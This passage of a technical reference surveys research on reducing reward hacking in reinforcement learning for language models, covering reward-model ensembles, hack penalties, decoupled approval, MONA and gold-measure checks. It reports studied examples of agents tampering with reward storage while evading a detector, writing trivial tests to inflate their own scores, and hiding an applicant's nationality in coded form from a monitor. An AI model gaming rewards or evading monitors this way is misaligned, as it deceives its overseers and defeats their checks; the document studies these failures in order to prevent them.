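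Coste and colleagues combined scores from several reward models. When picking the best of n answers, they saw no overoptimisation if they used the lowest score or penalised variance between the scores, but using the mean led to overoptimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got a similar benefit with less computation by giving one reward model three separate scoring heads. Both experiments used a larger reward model as the gold measure, so they can't reveal errors that it shares with the models being tested.

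Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. If raters liked long explanations and all three reward models learned from the same comparisons, a faulty patch with a long explanation might score 9 on each, making the lowest score 9 and the variance zero. *Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking*, a 2024 paper listed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), seems to summarize the method's value fairly in its title.

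*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight if several estimates of an action's value disagree or if human annotators disagree about it. Singha reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in simple grid worlds, and few safety violations even when the annotations were noisy.

The method assumes that the expected error is at most some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. A shared blind spot would break this assumption. The annotators in the experiments were simulated.

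### Penalising known hacks

When developers notice a particular hack, they often subtract points for it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this in a setting designed to reveal when a model has hacked its reward. With a flat penalty for each detected hack, the true reward kept improving throughout training. The benefit carried over to other programming tasks, where a stronger penalty cut a 7-billion-parameter model's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

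Removing hacks from the worked examples used to train the model before reinforcement learning worked even better, and hacking then stayed near zero. The examples need only one round of checking, so *Countdown-Code* recommends this wherever it is feasible. Both remedies require someone who can recognise a hack.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the search. During training, a language model periodically reads samples of the output and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone steadily raised its score, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. Some habits spread to most responses, and even to the trained model's reasoning,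 which the reward model didn't explicitly score. Adding the penalties made useful training last longer and improved the final results.

However, penalising the hacks a detector catches also favours hacks that avoid detection. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained a network to detect tampering in a simulated 3D world, and it caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. They then used the network to penalise an agent during training. The agent learned to move the physical blocks that stored its reward a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

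### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues propose a way to remove the incentive to tamper without having to detect it. Their method uses approval, a supervisor's judgment of an action that takes its long-term consequences into account. At each step:

1. The agent observes the situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to take and one to ask about.
3. It takes the first action, which may corrupt the feedback.
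4. It receives the supervisor's approval of the second action, including any corruption.
5. Training makes the second action more or less likely, according to that approval.

Suppose the coding assistant is equally likely to write a patch, which deserves an approval of 1, or to alter the log, which deserves 0. Altering the log adds 10 to whatever approval it records next. If the assistant gets feedback on the action it took, writing the patch scores 1 and altering the log scores 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupled feedback, the recorded approvals are:

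| Action taken | Approval recorded for "write the patch" | Approval recorded for "alter the log" |
|---|---|---|
| Write the patch | 1 | 0 |
| Alter the log | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

The corruption raises both averages by 5, so the difference between them is still 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering leaves the average training update unchanged if it adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible action.

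That condition can easily fail. Suppose the assistant convinces its supervisor that altering logs is good practice. Approval then rises for altering the log but not for writing the patch, so training favours tampering again. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption fall outside their assumption. The proof also holds only on average. In a single update, the assistant may alter the log, ask about altering the log and receive a 10, so large corruptions will make training noisier.

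In their main experiment, agents collected apples in a world where they could also knock the reward blocks about:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from training on approval, even without decoupling. An agent trained on approval considers only the current step, so it tampered when it came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is a far better source of approval than most developers will have.

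### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the same idea of training on one step at a time. They are concerned with hacks that need several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected future rewards.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) replaces the future rewards with a forecast:

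reward now + the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. The assistant can still learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

One of the experiments has a language model write tests for a programming task and then write code that has to pass them. It earns a reward for the tests if they are correct, even if they are very easy. Suppose correct tests earn 1, and code written afterwards earns 0.6 on average against thorough tests and 1 against trivial ones. The overseer's estimates might be 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones:

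| Tests written | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Trivial | 2.0 | 1.2 |

An overseer who couldn't tell thorough tests from trivial ones would give both the same estimate, so the model would have no reason to prefer either kind. If the overseer instead waited to see how well the code did, trivial tests would look better and the hack would return. Farquhar and colleagues found in an experiment that this can happen.

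In the coding task, the model given ordinary training earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but it did badly on independent, high-quality tests, where the MONA model did much better. MONA also prevented reward hacking in two other tasks. In a loan task, ordinary training taught a model to pass an applicant's nationality to itself in a coded form that a monitor didn't catch. In a grid world, an agent could block a camera and then score twice. MONA could still give good results with a noisy overseer. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they don't show how well the method works over long projects.

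Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. Under MONA, the coding assistant would therefore gain nothing from spending a day altering its log to get more reward later. It could still gain from an action that fools the overseer immediately, such as a single sycophantic answer. Decoupled approval deals with some single-step tampering, so the two methods could complement each other.

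AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought the risks from those systems were still limited.

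### A gold measure outside the reward

A developer can check whether any of these methods is working by plotting a gold measure alongside the reward during training. If the reward rises while the gold score falls, the system is overoptimising. A gold score that stays flat as the reward rises can also be a warning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case in which a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and its precision in identifying defects hadn't changed.

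The paper defines the signed gap as the proxy score minus the true score, and suggests subtracting the gap that existed before training. For the coding assistant at the start of this reference, this reduces the gap from 23 points to 13. The scores can be subtracted because both are shares of the same 100 patches.

According to the paper, the gap means little if the two scores have no common scale. Suppose a reward model's average score rises from 4 to 5, while the share of working patches rises from 60% to 66%. If the company treats 10 as full marks, training has widened the gap by 4 points. If it treats 6 as full marks, training has widened the gap by about 11 points. The patches are the same in both cases, so the company should report each score as well as the gap.

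A gold measure can also become a target, even if it never enters the reward. Suppose the company saves 20 versions of the assistant during training, and 75% of patches work in every one. It checks 100 patches from each version and keeps the version with the best result. The sampling error has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so the winner will appear to get about 83% right. Keeping the winner selects for error, just as picking the best of 100 patches does. The company makes a similar choice whenever it uses the gold measure to set a penalty, pick a stopping point or choose a method.

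Checking the winner on fresh patches would bring the estimate back to 75%. But if the gold measure has a blind spot, repeated choices will also favour versions that exploit it, and scoring fresh patches the same way won't reveal this. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, even the larger reward model that served as the true reward could be hacked under enough optimisation pressure. A different evaluator might reveal the problem, but using it on the old patches would miss a version that had memorised them. The company therefore needs a final check that uses new patches and a different evaluator, and that hasn't influenced earlier decisions.

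### Errors that help learning

It would seem natural to choose the reward that agrees most often with the gold measure. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why this can be a mistake. They study policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest case, training pushes the score that determines an answer's probability up or down at a rate of

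current probability × (reward − average reward).

Common answers therefore get a stronger push than rare ones. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer comes to dominate. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer is rarer than before and only slightly better than average, and learning almost stops.

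Suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average falls to −0.98, the push on the best answer is 0.020, and the mediocre answer gets a slight push downwards. The less accurate reward therefore leads to the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the accurate reward can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They also identify errors that usually do little harm, such as a wrong score that is still below average, or a wrong score for an answer the model almost never gives. The result for rare answers assumes bounded rewards and limited training, so it doesn't show that rare errors are safe under very strong optimisation. Harmful errors include the familiar one of giving a bad answer the highest reward, but giving it a middling reward can also do harm by slowing the model's progress towards a better answer.

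Based on this, they adjusted the usual accuracy score for reward models to ignore mistakes about answers that score below the model's current average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the gold measure. The adjusted score usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A short training run checked against a gold measure is probably still a better guide than either score.

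The same analysis applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once. In one version, each instruction was worth half a point, and in the other, the model got a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. Partial credit also sometimes succeeded where all-or-nothing scoring failed, and a model that never follows both instructions at the start can't learn from all-or-nothing scoring. A developer would have to measure how often the untrained model meets each requirement before choosing a scheme.
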